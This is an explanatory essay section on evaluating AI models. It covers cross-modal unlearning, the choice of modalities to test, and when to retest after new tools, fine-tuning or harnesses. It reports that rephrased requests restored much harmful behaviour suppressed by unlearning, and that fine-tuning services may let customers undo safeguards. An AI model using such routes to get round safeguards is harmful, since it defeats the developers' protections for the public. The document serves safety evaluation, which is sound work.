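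### Removing knowledge from one modality

A developer that finds dangerous knowledge in a model can try to remove that knowledge by further training, called unlearning. Most unlearning uses text. *One Modality to Forget Them All* (Balaji, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested whether unlearning carries over between text and images in LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS, three older models trained on both.

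Unlearning carries over unevenly between text and images. LLaVA gave harmful responses to 0.4% of harmful images after unlearning from text, but to 13.9% of harmful written requests after unlearning from images. The size of the gap depended on how each model combined images with text.

The 0.4% did not hold when the requests were presented differently. Across the three models, this change brought back as much as 58–69% of the behaviour that unlearning had suppressed. Balaji and colleagues suspect that the training mostly changed which answers the models would give and left much of the knowledge in place. The method makes this likely because it pushes a model away from harmful answers and towards a fixed refusal, and a model can learn to refuse without losing the knowledge.

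They also developed a better method, which concentrates the changes on the parts of the network that most affect the other modality. This cut LLaVA's 13.9% to 1.4%. But the method needs some examples in the other modality to find those parts, so it can only protect modalities the developer has thought of.

These models are small, and newer ones may behave differently. Unlearning also differs from leaving data out of training from the start. Still, a developer who uses text to remove knowledge from a model should repeat the test in every format the model accepts.

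### Whether untrained modalities deserve priority

Evaluators have limited time, and there is a good case for spending little of it on untrained modalities. A model's ability in such a modality adds risk only if it gives people something they can't easily get from a better tool. Someone who wants a fake photograph, for example, will use an image generator, which makes far more convincing pictures of people than a language model does by writing code.

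Gekker and colleagues recommend giving priority to testing capabilities that remove a bottleneck for an attacker, handle the hardest part of the work, or let an attacker operate at a much larger scale. In their example, an employee who wants to attack the company's own network gets little help from a model that can survey it from outside, because the employee already knows the network. By the same reasoning, a text-only model's ability to sketch a bicycle, or even a building, probably doesn't remove a bottleneck for any attacker.

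But specialised tools don't always stay ahead. *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), from the robot-software evaluation company Playground, ranks control systems by combining results from many tests. General language models hold the top two places, ahead of every system designed specifically for robots. Precision tasks showed no measurable progress between August 2025 and August 2026, then a 21-fold rise in the leader's odds over three months. An evaluator who had dropped those tests after a year without measurable progress would have missed the change.

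A specialised tool also needs a skilled user, and that may be the real bottleneck. A general agent can read the manual, write the code, run the tool and correct its mistakes, without being the best at any single step. The essay *Robot-Use Agents* suggests that such agents may soon use any physical robot, much as they already use digital tools. For now they are slow to respond and may be less reliable than established robot systems. Playground also finds that robots are slow and that most tasks on real robots remain unsolved.

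The other argument for testing is that developers may rely on leaving data out of training to prevent a capability that the model develops anyway. Llama 3.1 405B produced a detailed map of the continents without training on images. When a developer leaves a kind of data out of training and says the model can't handle it, that claim is a prediction that somebody has to check.

Both sides are partly right, because they are answering different questions. The bottleneck test is the better guide to which harms deserve an evaluator's time. Once an evaluator has chosen a harm, a modality's absence from the training data is a poor reason to exclude that modality from the test. The evaluator should test the model as an agent with the tools a real user would give it. For most harms, this will mean adding a few channels to an existing test rather than creating a separate programme for every sense.

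### When to test again

If a later change lets a model receive, produce or learn something that the conditions of a test excluded, the upper bound from that test no longer covers the new system. The following changes are the most likely to matter:

| Change | An example of the difference it can make | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| A new tool | A tool that aligned the objects raised GPT-5.2 from at most 62.5% to at least 85% on cube puzzles | Tasks that failed at a step the tool now performs |
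| A new output format | GPT-4o imitated users' voices | Old tests in the new format, plus tests of what only that format allows |
| A new fine-tuning route | Qwen2.5 7B went from 42.5% to 75.3% on questions about pitch | Failed tasks, after fine-tuning |
| A new encoder or image training | Removing one internal direction hurt Chameleon's written navigation but barely affected LLaMA's | Tests in text as well as in the new modality |
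| A new harness or form of memory | GPT-6 Astra went from 62.7% to 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort | Long tasks |

Fine-tuning is easy to overlook because it can become available without any change to the model. Bowen and colleagues point out that customers who can fine-tune a model through a company's online service may be able to undo the model's safeguards. The same customers may also be able to teach it to use a new channel. An evaluation done before the service opened covers neither possibility.

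Retesting after every small update would be expensive, so it helps to compare the cost with what a test might prevent. Let p be the chance that a change has carried the model over a dangerous threshold, d the chance that a retest would detect this, L the loss that detecting it would prevent, and C the cost of the retest. The retest is worthwhile if

p × d × L > C

Suppose a retest costs $200,000, would detect half of all such cases and could prevent a loss of $1 billion. It pays for itself if p is above 200,000 / (0.5 × 1,000,000,000), or 1 in 2,500. False alarms raise the bar. If the retest has a 1% chance of wrongly delaying a safe model, at a cost of $50 million, that adds $500,000 to the expected cost, and p would have to be above about 1 in 700. (All these figures are invented.)

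Nobody can estimate p that precisely, but evaluators can often tell when it is too large to ignore. If a model failed a task only because it couldn't see the result of its work, p is probably much higher than 1 in 700 when the developer gives it a camera, but practically zero when the developer adds a new colour scheme to the app. A score just below the threshold also deserves an earlier retest than one far below it.

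Someone other than the developer may make the change. A customer can connect a model to a robot arm that didn't exist when the evaluator tested the model, and the model's version number will stay the same. A developer whose safety case relies on the model's inability therefore has to track what other people are building, and reopen the case when somebody releases a tool that could supply what the model lacked.
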